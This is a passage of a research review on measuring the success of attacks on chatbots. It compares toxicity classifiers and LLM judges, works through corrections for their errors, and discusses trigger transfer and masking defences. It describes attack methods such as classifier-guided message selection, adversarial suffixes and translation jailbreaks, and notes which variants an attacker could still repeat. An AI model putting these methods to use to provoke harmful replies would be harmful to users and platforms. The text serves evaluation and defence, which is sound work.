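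Mehrabi and colleagues considered Perspective the closest of the three classifiers to human judgement. They based this on comparing the classifiers and reading examples, and did not report how often each one agreed with people on individual replies. Their view is a fair reason to treat Perspective as the main scorer in their study, but a weak reason to dismiss the safety classifier's ranking.

Si and colleagues scored replies with a list of offensive words, Perspective and the same safety classifier. The table shows the results for ToxicBuddy's basic queries and for the version in which each query starts with a common three-word sequence.

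| Queries | Chatbot | Perspective | Safety classifier | Word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | BlenderBot (medium) | 3.27% | 2.90% | 0.07% |
| Basic | BlenderBot (large) | 6.67% | 5.80% | 0.10% |
| Basic | DialoGPT | 8.27% | 3.70% | 0.00% |
| Common openings | BlenderBot (medium) | 3.97% | 3.47% | 0.10% |
| Common openings | BlenderBot (large) | 9.90% | 8.63% | 0.20% |
| Common openings | DialoGPT | 10.70% | 3.27% | 0.00% |

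As before, only the Perspective column leaves out toxic replies to toxic queries, which can only lower its figures.

On the two BlenderBots, Perspective and the safety classifier nearly agree. On DialoGPT, the safety classifier flags less than half as many replies as Perspective does, and this changes the ranking of the chatbots. With the basic queries, DialoGPT is the easiest to provoke according to Perspective, and the large BlenderBot is the easiest according to the safety classifier. With 3,000 queries per chatbot, neither difference is likely to be due to chance.

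Whether the common openings appear to strengthen the attack also depends on the scorer. On DialoGPT, they raised the Perspective rate from 8.27% to 10.70%, but the safety classifier's rate fell from 3.70% to 3.27%, a drop small enough to be chance.

The human check by Si and colleagues can't show which classifier is right about DialoGPT, because only 50 of the 950 sentences they labelled were DialoGPT replies. If 8% of its replies are toxic, the sample would contain about four toxic ones. The 92.9% agreement with Perspective is also less impressive than it sounds, because high agreement is likely when most sentences are harmless. The correlation between the labels and the Perspective scores was 0.54.

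The word list flagged almost nothing on any chatbot. It detects only the words on it, so it can miss insults that contain no swear words. Perspective gave a score of 0.676 to one such reply, in which BlenderBot told the user "you are a bad person". DialoGPT's rate of 0.00% shows that it used none of the listed words, but it is almost no evidence that its replies were harmless.

### What the selecting classifier changes

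To choose among the ten candidate messages in UTSC, Mehrabi and colleagues tried each classifier alone and the average of all three. The table gives the average Perspective scores of the message and the reply for UTSC-1 (the most toxic candidate), UTSC-2 (the least toxic candidate that reaches the threshold) and UTSC-3 (the least toxic of all).

| Selecting classifier | UTSC-1: message | reply | UTSC-2: message | reply | UTSC-3: message | reply |
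|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Toxic-bert | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Perspective | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Safety classifier | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

Perspective has an advantage in the message columns because it both selects and scores the candidates there. Of any ten candidates, the one that Perspective ranks highest also has the highest Perspective score. Its 0.61 under UTSC-1 and 0.05 under UTSC-3 therefore don't show that it is better at selecting.

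The reply columns are a fairer comparison, since the attacker chooses the message without seeing the reply. Under UTSC-1, the replies average between 0.19 and 0.21 whichever classifier selects the message, and the choice of classifier matters far less than the selection rule. The published variances imply a standard error of about 0.02 for each average, so the differences between classifiers could easily be chance.

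When the safety classifier selects the attack, UTSC-2 draws replies nearly as toxic as UTSC-1 does (0.19 against 0.20) with milder messages (0.42 against 0.53). If this result holds, an attacker might get a similar effect from a less conspicuous message. It needs a larger test, because the gap between this 0.19 and the 0.15 of the standard UTSC-2 attack is less than two standard errors.

An attacker therefore seems to lose little by selecting with Toxic-bert alone, the version of the attack that will remain repeatable after Perspective closes.

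### Does success on other classifiers show real toxicity?

When the attacker selected messages with Toxic-bert alone, the attack still succeeded according to the other two classifiers, at rates comparable to those when all three were used for selection. It also transferred when the attacker used Perspective or the safety classifier instead. Mehrabi and colleagues concluded that the attack draws toxic language from the chatbot "rather than fooling the toxicity classifier".

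The experiment is good evidence against overfitting, in which the attacker exploits the quirks of one classifier. That risk was already limited because UTSC selects among messages and draws a single reply. The risk is much higher for an attack that samples many replies and keeps the one with the highest score, because each extra reply is another chance of a false positive.

However, the experiment can't rule out mistakes that all three classifiers share. As an invented example, suppose that 10% of replies are toxic, and that each classifier catches 80% of the toxic replies and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 100 replies, one classifier then flags 8 toxic and 9 harmless ones, so a flagged reply has a 47% chance of being toxic. If the classifiers make their mistakes independently, a reply that all three flag has a 98% chance. The chance stays at 47% if they all make exactly the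 same mistakes, because the second and third classifiers then flag the same replies as the first.

The classifiers' training data overlap, so they probably share some errors but not all. Mehrabi and colleagues reported each classifier's success rate but not how often the classifiers flagged the same reply. Three classifiers could each flag 20 out of 100 replies without any two flagging the same one.

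*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured shared errors among four newer judges, language models that decide whether a chatbot's reply to a harmful request is itself harmful. People labelled more than 6,000 replies obtained with five attacks on four chatbots. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges were right only slightly more than half the time. Three of them were right on between 51% and 59% of replies overall, but on only 17% to 30% of the replies that all the other judges had got wrong. If the judges' errors were independent, each judge's accuracy would not have depended on whether the others were wrong.

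These accuracies are for hard cases, because people labeled only replies that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out the obvious refusals that any judge gets right. An incorrect human label would also make all the judges look wrong at once. But a few bad labels are unlikely to explain the whole drop, and for several kinds of request the judges were almost unanimous and still mostly disagreed with the human labels. Agreement among classifiers is therefore weaker evidence than you would expect from their number.

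The human ratings in Mehrabi and colleagues' study matter more for this reason. People who read the whole conversation are unlikely to make the same mistakes as three classifiers that learned from isolated comments. Their figure of around 20% shows that a good part of the measured effect is real, but leaves its size uncertain. The range given earlier for 20 successes in 100, from about 13% to 29%, is a 95% Wilson interval. For a measured share $\hat p$ in $n$ attempts, the interval is

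$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z=1.96$. This is only a rough guide here, because the 20% is a share of individual ratings, three for each conversation, and not of majority labels.

Because the raters saw only conversations with an attack, the 20% may also include replies that would have seemed toxic anyway.

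### Newer tests of the scorer

Research on newer chatbots has examined scoring more closely, mostly for attacks meant to make a chatbot comply with a harmful request. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), of which 66 reported a success rate. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took their definition from earlier work or left it to the judging model.

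Wan and colleagues then ran eight evaluators on the same replies. They attacked two chatbots, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used collection. One attack, GCG, adds an optimised string to the request. One of the researchers labelled all 1,040 replies to this attack under a written criterion and counted 48 successes. The table shows the human labels and six of the evaluators. The GPT-4o rows come from prompting this OpenAI model to judge the reply.

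| Evaluator | Success rate, Llama-2 | Success rate, Llama-3 | Successes missed (of 48) | False alarms (of 992) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| Search for refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, score from 1 to 5 | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
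| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

The measured rates range from 1.9% to 7.7%. Under the HarmBench classifier, Llama-2 is the weaker model, but the difference is not significant after Wan and colleagues correct for multiple comparisons. Under OpenAI Moderation, Llama-3 is weaker, and the difference remains significant after the correction. The human labels show little difference between the two models.

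This reversal arises because the evaluators made different errors. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successes on Llama-3, and 14 of these were replies to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 34 Llama-3 replies, and 32 of these contained a standard refusal phrase. Most were refusals to explain how to make bombs or other weapons. OpenAI Moderation scored the reply without the request, so it could flag a refusal as dangerous because it mentioned a bomb.

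GPT-4o's scores from 1 to 5 gave an overall success rate of 4.6%, the same as the human labels. The rates matched because GPT-4o missed a third of the successes but counted an equal number of failures as successes.

The 4.6% also depends on counting scores of 3 or more as successes. When Wan and colleagues counted only the maximum score of 5, as some papers do, the rate fell to 1.3% on the same judgements. With a different GPT-4o prompt that used a 0 to 10 scale, the rate stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% at every threshold they tried, because the scores clustered at the two ends.

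Large differences between attacks were much more consistent across evaluators. A second attack, which alters the model itself to suppress refusals, beat GCG by at least 58 percentage points according to every evaluator. The choice of classifier is therefore most likely to change the ranking when the attacks' scores are close, as they were in both 2022 studies.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three chatbots with 50 requests, and found that one attack's very high success rate fell almost to zero when the scoring method changed. This attack translates the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, and translates the reply back. It succeeded in 96.0% of cases when any reply without a refusal phrase counted, and in 2.7% when the language model Qwen3 scored how specific and convincing the answer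 was. It ranked first by the phrase search and last by Qwen3. In a sample of 50 replies from one chatbot, 31 merely translated the request back into English.

Qwen3 was not the strictest scorer for every attack. For an attack that wraps the request in science fiction, it gave a success rate of 37.3%, while a third method, a trained classifier, gave 0%. The three methods also chose differently among several replies to the same request, so some of these gaps come from selection rather than scoring.

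The effect can be larger still when the same model guides the attack and scores it. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) ran an improved version of GCG with three language models as judges, all given the same short prompt. The success rate was 6% with Qwen, 10% with Ministral and 88% with Gemma. Each judge also guided its own run of the attack, so the three rates describe different replies, and the 82-point spread combines the effects of selection and scoring.

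Davis and colleagues propose asking narrower questions. One model reads only the reply and infers which request it answers, and further comparisons check whether that inferred request matches the original better than similar decoys do. This method reduced the spread for the same attack to 12 points. Judges that never reported a success would have no spread at all, so a small spread doesn't prove accuracy. On average, the method came closer to human labels than the simple prompt did, but it missed many successful attacks.

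None of these percentages applies to toxicity in conversation. Wan and colleagues also tried a toxicity classifier but left it out of their comparison because it flagged only 3 of the 1,040 replies and none of the 48 successes. Such a classifier can miss instructions for a crime because they can be polite. Older chatbots such as DialoGPT also rarely refuse, so a search for refusal phrases would be useless on them.

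The causes of error carry over better between the two fields. Perspective sometimes wrongly flags text that names groups, much as OpenAI Moderation sometimes wrongly flags refusals that mention bombs. In both fields, a classifier can make different mistakes on different chatbots, and errors can cancel out in the total. The toxicity studies published too few human labels to show how often this happened.

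### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together suffice for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that both rates estimate quantities worth comparing. Four things define such a quantity: what counts as success, which inputs the attacker starts from, what the attacker knows and is allowed to do, and how several attempts combine into one result. The second, measurement validity, is that each measured rate is a sound estimate of its quantity. A larger sample wouldn't fix a violation of the first condition, which they compare to judging two medical treatments by two-year survival for one and three-year survival for the other.

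Even a perfect classifier could not make UTSC-1's rate of around 20% on DialoGPT comparable with ToxicBuddy's 8.27%. Mehrabi and colleagues attacked the small DialoGPT on the third turn of a conversation and counted every toxic reply. Si and colleagues attacked the medium DialoGPT with single messages and counted only toxic replies to non-toxic queries.

The comparison of UAT with UTSC-1 in Mehrabi and colleagues' study meets the first condition much better, because both attacks faced the same chatbot, conversation topics and number of attempts. It may not meet the second condition, because the classifiers may make more mistakes on replies to gibberish than on replies to fluent messages, and nobody published error rates for each attack. The same doubt applies to the comparison of DialoGPT with the large BlenderBot in Si and colleagues' study, where both chatbots received the same queries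 but the two classifiers ranked them differently.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each attack and each target model. They cite an earlier study in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model, for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake on other models. An overall accuracy figure would not have revealed this difference between models.

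### Correcting a success rate for errors

Once an evaluator knows how often the classifier errs, they can correct the measured rate. Let $m$ be the measured rate. Solving the earlier formula for the true rate gives

$$\alpha=\frac{m-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}},$$

where TPR is again the share of real successes that the classifier flags, and FPR the share of failures that it flags by mistake. The numerator removes the false alarms and the denominator makes up for the misses.

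In a hypothetical test, a gibberish trigger and a fluent message each draw 1,000 replies from the same chatbot. People label a sample of the replies to each attack to estimate the classifier's error rates.

| | Gibberish trigger | Fluent message |
|---|---|---|
| Measured rate | 21.5% | 18.0% |
| TPR | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| FPR | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Corrected rate | 10% | 20% |

For the gibberish trigger, the corrected toxicity rate is $(0.215-0.15)/(0.80-0.15)=0.065/0.65=0.10$. Of its 215 flagged replies, 80 are toxic and 135 are false alarms, and the classifier missed another 20 toxic replies. For the fluent message, the corrected rate is $(0.18-0.05)/(0.70-0.05)=0.13/0.65=0.20$. The fluent message therefore produces toxic replies twice as often as the gibberish trigger, even though its measured rate was lower.

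*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction that needs labels only for flagged replies. It multiplies the measured success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that really are harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest measured rate had the lowest rate after this correction. That attack tries many variations of a request and keeps the most promising reply, so the judge has many chances to wrongly flag a harmless reply.

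In the invented example, the precision for the gibberish trigger is 80/215, or about 37%. The corrected rate is 8%, below the true rate of 10%, because this method ignores the 20 toxic replies the classifier missed. It therefore tends to give too low a rate when the classifier misses many successes. It can also mislead in a comparison if the classifier misses more successes for one attack than for another.

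The full correction depends heavily on the estimated error rates. Suppose the evaluator estimated the FPR of 0.15 from 200 harmless replies to the gibberish trigger, of which the classifier had flagged 30. The 95% interval for the FPR runs from about 0.107 to 0.206. At the lower end, the corrected success rate is about 16%, and at the upper end it is under 2%. The problem grows as TPR and FPR get closer, because the denominator shrinks. If they are equal, the classifier's flags carry no information and no correction is possible.

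Error rates from one system can also be badly wrong for another. In Wan and colleagues' data for both chatbots combined, OpenAI Moderation flagged 13 of the 48 successes and 45 of the 992 failures, so its TPR was 0.271 and its FPR 0.045. Correcting each chatbot's measured success rate with these combined figures changes it from 3.5% to −4.8% for Llama-2 and from 7.7% to 14.0% for Llama-3. The rates based on human labels are 4.2% and 5.0%, so the correction makes the comparison between the chatbots less accurate. It fails because the classifier wrongly flagged about 2% of Llama-2's failures but 7% of Llama-3's.

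This is another reason to label a separate sample for each pairing of attack and chatbot. The sample has to include replies the classifier did not flag. When successes are rare, few of those replies are misses, so estimating the TPR takes many labels.

Running several classifiers can reduce the amount of human labelling. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, all eight evaluators rejected 918 of the 1,040 replies and accepted 10. They disagreed on the remaining 112, which contained 39 of the 48 human-labelled successes. Accepting the unanimous verdicts and labelling only the disputed replies would have given 49 successes, a rate of 4.7%, compared with 4.6% from labelling every reply.

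That result came from eight evaluators of different kinds, including phrase matching, trained classifiers and prompted language models. Three toxicity classifiers with overlapping training data would probably share more of their errors, and labelling only their disagreements would leave the shared errors in the count. Researchers should also label a random sample of the replies on which the classifiers agree.

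## Choosing the conversations and the chatbots

Even if people labelled every reply correctly, the success rate would still depend on which conversations the evaluator starts and which chatbot answers. The 2022 studies varied different parts of the conversation, which may be why their results seem to disagree. Mehrabi and colleagues changed the opening sentence, then attacked in the same way each time, and found that the topic made little difference. Si and colleagues changed the message itself, and the rates they measured varied more than tenfold between sources of messages.

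### The opening topic

Mehrabi and colleagues report that the attack can work "as well or even better" on the 50 conversations with neutral Wizard of Wikipedia topics than on the 50 with more sensitive Reddit topics. They compare the two groups in a bar chart, without exact counts or a significance test.

Fifty conversations per topic can reveal only large differences between topics. If the attack succeeds in 10 of the 50 on one topic, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 11% to 33%. The other topic would need about 20 successes for chance to be an unlikely explanation of the difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 20% and 30%, an evaluator would need about 290 conversations per topic. The experiment therefore shows that the attack can succeed without a sensitive topic, but it doesn't rule out an effect of topic on the success rate.

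The opening sentence also controls the topic only loosely. The attack comes on the third turn, after DialoGPT has written a message for each side, and the conversation may have drifted by then. The topic can influence only the reply under UAT, but it also influences the attacker's message under UTSC.

In one of the paper's examples, the conversation opens with a sentence about adoring cats, and the attack makes the chatbot reply "I hate cats". Toxic-bert must have flagged this reply, because the defence replaces it in the example and acts only on flagged replies. A success rate counts "I hate cats" the same as a racist reply in a conversation about immigration, so equal rates on neutral and sensitive topics could hide a large difference in harm. Reporting insults, threats and identity attacks separately for each topic would show this difference.

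The comparison by topic also covers only conversations that contain an attack. Suppose sensitive topics draw toxic replies 6% of the time without an attack, and neutral topics 1% of the time. If the rate under attack is 20% for both, the attack adds 14 percentage points for sensitive topics and 19 for neutral topics.

Mehrabi and colleagues' manual attacks did not use an opening sentence from either dataset, because the human attacker chose the subject. The manual attacks' 10% success rate therefore comes from different conversations than the automatic attacks, so the two can be compared only roughly.

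### The source of the messages

Before building ToxicBuddy, Si and colleagues sent posts from 4chan's politics board and four Reddit forums to the smallest BlenderBot and to TwitterBot. The posts were 5 to 20 words long. People had written them for threads on those sites, but the chatbots received each post alone, as the first message of a conversation.

The table gives BlenderBot's published non-toxic-to-toxic rate. The last four columns extend the earlier 4chan calculation to the Reddit forums and give the chance that a single toxic or non-toxic post gets a toxic reply.

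| Source | Toxic posts | BlenderBot: published rate | BlenderBot: toxic post | BlenderBot: non-toxic post | TwitterBot: toxic post | TwitterBot: non-toxic post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, politics | 28.2% | 5.21% | 11.3% | 7.3% | 15.3% | 3.7% |
| Reddit, funny | 18.1% | 0.52% | 4.3% | 0.6% | 9.3% | 1.3% |
| Reddit, movies | 12.9% | 0.45% | 4.0% | 0.5% | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Reddit, politics | 16.0% | 0.97% | 6.5% | 1.2% | 13.1% | 1.7% |
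| Reddit, world news | 16.6% | 0.68% | 5.0% | 0.8% | 10.9% | 1.4% |

The published rates mix two quantities. Let $w$ be the share of posts that are toxic, and let $r_T$ and $r_N$ be the chances that a toxic and a non-toxic post draw a toxic reply. The two kinds of pair then make up these shares of the total:

$$\text{toxic to toxic}=w\,r_T,\qquad \text{non-toxic to toxic}=(1-w)\,r_N.$$

If half the 4chan posts had been toxic, the shares for an unchanged BlenderBot would have been 5.6% for toxic posts and 3.6% for non-toxic ones, instead of 3.17% and 5.21%.

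Separating the two quantities also shows whether 4chan draws more toxic replies simply because more of its posts are toxic. Counting replies to all posts, BlenderBot gave toxic replies to 8.4% of the 4chan posts and 2.0% of those from Reddit's politics forum. If 4chan had the politics forum's share of toxic posts but kept its own values of $r_T$ and $r_N$, its rate would be

$$0.1595\times 11.3\% + 0.8405\times 7.3\% \approx 7.9\%.$$

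The mix of posts therefore explains only about half a percentage point of the 6.4-point gap. On TwitterBot, the actual rates are 7.0% and 3.6%, and the adjusted 4chan rate is 5.6%, so the mix explains 1.4 points of the 3.4-point gap.

Most of the difference on BlenderBot comes from 4chan's non-toxic posts, which drew toxic replies about six times as often as non-toxic posts from the Reddit politics forum. Subject can't account for this gap, because both sources discuss politics. Si and colleagues chose the Reddit forum partly because its subject is close to that of the 4chan board. Subject does seem to matter within Reddit, where, on both chatbots, non-toxic posts about politics drew toxic replies roughly twice as often as those about films.

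Part of the explanation may be that "non-toxic" covers every score below 0.5. The average Perspective score was 0.346 for 4chan posts and 0.243 for posts from the politics forum, so more of 4chan's non-toxic posts may lie just under the threshold. Wording may also matter. Si and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a rare word in an otherwise generic question can push a chatbot towards near-random text, some of it toxic. Comparing posts with the same subject and similar toxicity scores would show how much of the gap remains.

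Classifier errors are a bigger problem than chance in samples this large. Three of the researchers labelled a sample of queries and replies, and by majority vote they judged only 53% of the texts that Perspective flagged to be toxic. If Perspective wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless replies, false alarms alone would produce a non-toxic-to-toxic rate of about 0.35% on the film posts, most of the published 0.45%. The same error rate would barely affect the 5.21% for 4chan. The gap between the two sources is therefore probably real, unless Perspective makes far more mistakes on replies to 4chan posts. The small differences among the Reddit forums are less certain.

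### The same messages on different chatbots

Si and colleagues also sent the same sets of queries to three chatbots that they had not used to build ToxicBuddy. Besides their own queries, they used three sets written by people: polite conversation, offensive messages from Dinan and colleagues' workers, and messages from conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. They trained the "selected clusters" version of ToxicBuddy only on the 25 groups of posts that had drawn the most toxic replies. The table shows the non-toxic-to-toxic rate, as measured by Perspective, and the share of all replies that Xu and colleagues' safety classifier flagged.

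| Queries | Perspective: BlenderBot (medium) | BlenderBot (large) | DialoGPT | Safety classifier: BlenderBot (medium) | BlenderBot (large) | DialoGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite conversation | 0.71% | 0.71% | 0.00% | 0.31% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| Offensive messages | 0.67% | 1.00% | 0.67% | 0.33% | 1.00% | 0.00% |
| Attempts to provoke a chatbot | 2.01% | 3.50% | 1.69% | 1.69% | 3.07% | 1.27% |
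| ToxicBuddy, basic | 3.27% | 6.67% | 8.27% | 2.90% | 5.80% | 3.70% |
| ToxicBuddy, selected clusters | 4.03% | 10.57% | 10.43% | 3.67% | 9.43% | 3.63% |

By Perspective's scores, DialoGPT has or ties for the lowest rate of toxic replies on all three human-written sets, but has the highest on ToxicBuddy's basic queries. It also did best on toxic sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, giving toxic replies to 1.10% of them, compared with 1.73% for the medium BlenderBot and 5.33% for the large one. An evaluator who used only human-written messages would have picked DialoGPT as the safest of the three. The shift is smaller by the safety classifier's count, with DialoGPT moving from last place to second on the basic queries and tying with the medium BlenderBot on the selected clusters.

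One possible reason is that ToxicBuddy was trained on posts that had drawn toxic replies from TwitterBot. TwitterBot was fine-tuned on Twitter conversations and DialoGPT on Reddit ones, so the two may share weaknesses that the BlenderBots, fine-tuned on more careful dialogue, do not. If so, the ranking of the three could change with a version of ToxicBuddy built from another chatbot.

Si and colleagues conclude that ToxicBuddy provokes these chatbots more often than the human-written sets do. The offensive messages had an average toxicity score of 0.671, so Perspective's non-toxic-to-toxic rate leaves many of them out and is a poor test of this conclusion for that set. ToxicBuddy also leads by the safety classifier's count, which includes those messages. The offensive set also seems small. Every rate for it is a multiple of one third of a percent, which would fit about 300 messages, so a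 rate of 1.00% may mean three replies. The attempts to provoke a chatbot come from longer conversations, but the study tested single messages, and some of them may have been less provocative without the earlier turns.

The number of queries can also make a result look more precise than it is, because ToxicBuddy's queries resemble one another. Take the version that starts each query with one of 30 common openings, and suppose that each opening has 100 queries. If $\rho$ measures how much success depends on the opening, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely, the 3,000 queries carry about as much information as

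$$\frac{3000}{1+(100-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With an invented value of 0.05 for $\rho$, that is about 500. The margin of error on the large BlenderBot's rate of 9.90% would then grow from about 1.1 percentage points to 2.6, if the evaluator wants to generalise beyond these 30 openings.

### Why chatbots differ

The large BlenderBot gave toxic replies about twice as often as the medium one, and Si and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models tend to be more vulnerable. But this inference rests on one pair of models, and the medium model was also distilled from the large one, meaning that it learned by imitating the large model's outputs. Its lower rate could come from its size, the distillation or both.

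They attribute the gap between the medium BlenderBot and DialoGPT, which are similar in size, to training data. This is plausible because DialoGPT's Reddit conversations are probably less polite than the datasets used to fine-tune BlenderBot. But the two models also differ in design, and the gap shrinks when the safety classifier scores the replies. Training the same design on each dataset would test the explanation better.

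The widest gap is between the two chatbots that Si and colleagues used to build ToxicBuddy. The non-toxic-to-toxic rate was 2.70% on the small BlenderBot and 23.47% on TwitterBot (the paper's conclusion gives 23.87%, apparently by mistake). Each chatbot was tested with queries built from its own weaknesses, so the two tests differed in both chatbot and queries. When both chatbots received the same 4chan posts, the order was reversed, with 5.21% for BlenderBot and 2.68% for TwitterBot.

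Si and colleagues suggest that the small BlenderBot is very sensitive to wording, so a new query similar to a successful one often fails. An evaluator could test this by sending it both the original successful posts and close paraphrases of them. Sending each chatbot the queries built from the other would show how much of the ninefold gap between them is due to the queries.

The settings for generating replies are also part of the chatbot under test. Si and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several likely partial replies and extends them word by word. They also set a minimum reply length of 10 tokens, which rules out replies such as "Yes." that a classifier can't judge without context. Beam search normally gives the same reply each time to the same message, so repeated attempts add nothing. If the chatbot instead picks words at random according to their probability, its replies vary,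 and an attacker with several tries is more likely to succeed. Two evaluators who use different settings can get different success rates from the same model and queries.

### Transfer between chatbots

ToxicBuddy's queries transferred to three chatbots it had never contacted, but their success rate fell from 23.47% on TwitterBot to between 3.27% and 8.27% on the new ones. A low rate on a new chatbot can mean that the queries transfer badly or that the chatbot is hard to provoke with this method. The second explanation may apply to the BlenderBots, because even queries built from the small BlenderBot's own replies succeeded only 2.70% of the time, less often than the transferred queries did on the medium BlenderBot.

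To tell whether a chatbot resists the attack method or only the borrowed queries, the evaluator has to build a version of the attack on that chatbot. Suppose borrowed queries succeed 3% of the time on each of two chatbots, but versions built on each target succeed 4% of the time on the first and 30% on the second. The first chatbot resists the method, while the second resists only the borrowed queries, so its 3% would make it look safer than it is.

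Si and colleagues also report only how many queries succeeded on each chatbot, not which ones. Of the 3,000 basic queries, about 98 succeeded on the medium BlenderBot, 200 on the large one and 248 on DialoGPT. If success on the large BlenderBot and on DialoGPT were unrelated, about 17 queries would work on both. If every query that worked on the large BlenderBot also worked on DialoGPT, 200 would. The results therefore show that a list of queries transfers between chatbots, but not that any particular query does. The overlap matters more than the totals to someone who wants to publish one message that works on every chatbot.

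Newer work on transfer mostly concerns jailbreaks, attacks that make a safety-trained model comply with a request it should refuse. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade and colleagues tested triggers on 13 open models and found that transfer between them was inconsistent. They also found that models trained by preference optimisation, which learn from comparisons between better and worse replies, were extremely hard to jailbreak, while models that had learned safe behaviour by imitating example replies were much less robust.

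"Universal" in that title means that a trigger works across models. Wallace and colleagues used the word for triggers that work across inputs, so the finding doesn't contradict their 2019 result. Meade and colleagues have since changed the title.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, say it is well established that nonsense strings added to the end of a request often transfer, meaning that they work on requests and models they were not optimised for. The paper identifies three statistical properties that correlate strongly with successful transfer, one of which concerns the request before the attacker adds anything to it. The choice of requests could therefore change how well an attack seems to transfer, even if the trigger and the models stay the same.

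Claims that a trigger "often transfers" and that it "transfers inconsistently" can both be true. If a trigger succeeds 60% of the time on four models and never on nine others, testing only the four would show strong transfer, while testing all 13 would show an average success rate of about 18%. Neither figure describes any of the nine models on which the trigger fails. Results for each model, grouped by type of safety training, are more useful than an average over the models the evaluator happened to choose.

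These findings apply only indirectly to toxicity triggers. A chatbot that resists dangerous requests may still be uncivil when a user provokes it, so its civility needs a separate test.

Researchers repeating ToxicBuddy on a current chatbot can send the old queries unchanged to test whether they transfer, then build new queries from the chatbot's own replies to test the method. UTSC is harder to repeat because Mehrabi and colleagues used DialoGPT as both attacker and defender. If a current chatbot takes both roles, its safety training may make both the attacker's messages and the defender's replies milder, and either change could lower the success rate. Keeping DialoGPT as the attacker would hold the method of writing messages fixed, but the messages would still vary with the new chatbot's earlier replies.

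## Testing defences that rely on a toxicity classifier

To test a defence, an evaluator runs the same attack with and without it and compares the number of toxic replies. Mehrabi and colleagues report the percentage drop as "defense effectiveness". A chatbot that gave only useless but non-toxic replies would score perfectly, so the evaluator also needs to measure conversational quality. The classifier that sets off the defence needs a separate test, because the defence does nothing about toxic text that the classifier misses.

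### Changing the subject or masking words

One defence, used in Xu and colleagues' two-stage chatbots, replaces a flagged reply with a suggestion to change the subject to a topic picked at random from a list of 1,087 safe ones. The replacement is harmless, but it ignores what the user said, and every false alarm needlessly interrupts the conversation.

Mehrabi and colleagues wanted the chatbot to stay on the subject. Their defence works as follows:

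1. The chatbot drafts a reply and Toxic-bert scores it. If the score is below the threshold, the chatbot sends the draft.
2. Otherwise, an explanation tool finds the token in the draft that did most to make Toxic-bert flag it.
3. Another tool finds the token in the attacker's message that did most to make the chatbot produce the flagged token.
4. The defence masks that token in the message, and the chatbot drafts a new reply.
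5. Toxic-bert scores the new draft. If it flags this one too, the defence repeats the process and masks more of the message.

Suppose the attacker sends A B C D and the chatbot drafts P Q R. If Toxic-bert's classification depends mainly on Q, and Q depends mainly on C, the chatbot responds to A B [mask] D instead.

Masking one token was enough for every attack except UAT-LM, where about a tenth of cases needed two or three. Masking the trigger itself cut toxic replies by only 71% for UAT and 77% for UAT-LM, and a real defender could not do this without knowing the trigger. The explanation tools did better because the harmful part of a message is often outside the trigger.

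Human raters judged 27 conversations for each defence, with three raters per conversation. They gave masking the highest scores for fluency and relevance, while changing the subject scored poorly on relevance. These scores are good evidence that the defences differ in quality, but 27 conversations are too few to show much about safety. Even if none of the 27 replies had been toxic, the 95% interval for the true rate of toxic replies would reach about 12%.

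One round of masking also cut toxic replies by 70% when people attacked the chatbot by hand. Few of those attacks had succeeded without masking, so this percentage is uncertain.

### When the guarding classifier also keeps the score

Both defences were 100% effective by Toxic-bert's verdict, which was almost guaranteed for masking. Suppose that masking had no effect at all, and that half of the redrafted replies were toxic. Suppose also that Toxic-bert catches 80% of toxic replies and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The share of accepted replies that are toxic would be

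$$\frac{0.5\times 0.2}{0.5\times 0.2+0.5\times 0.95}\approx 0.17.$$

The measured effectiveness would still be 100%, although one accepted reply in six was toxic.

Mehrabi and colleagues therefore also scored the defended replies with Perspective and the safety classifier, and both flagged fewer replies after every attack. Their clearest figures come from an experiment without an attacker, in which GPT-2 continued the 100,000 prompts in RealToxicityPrompts with a single round of masking. The number of toxic continuations fell by 81% according to Toxic-bert, 31% according to Perspective and 23% according to the safety classifier. Further rounds would push the 81% towards 100%, but the other two figures would not necessarily rise too.

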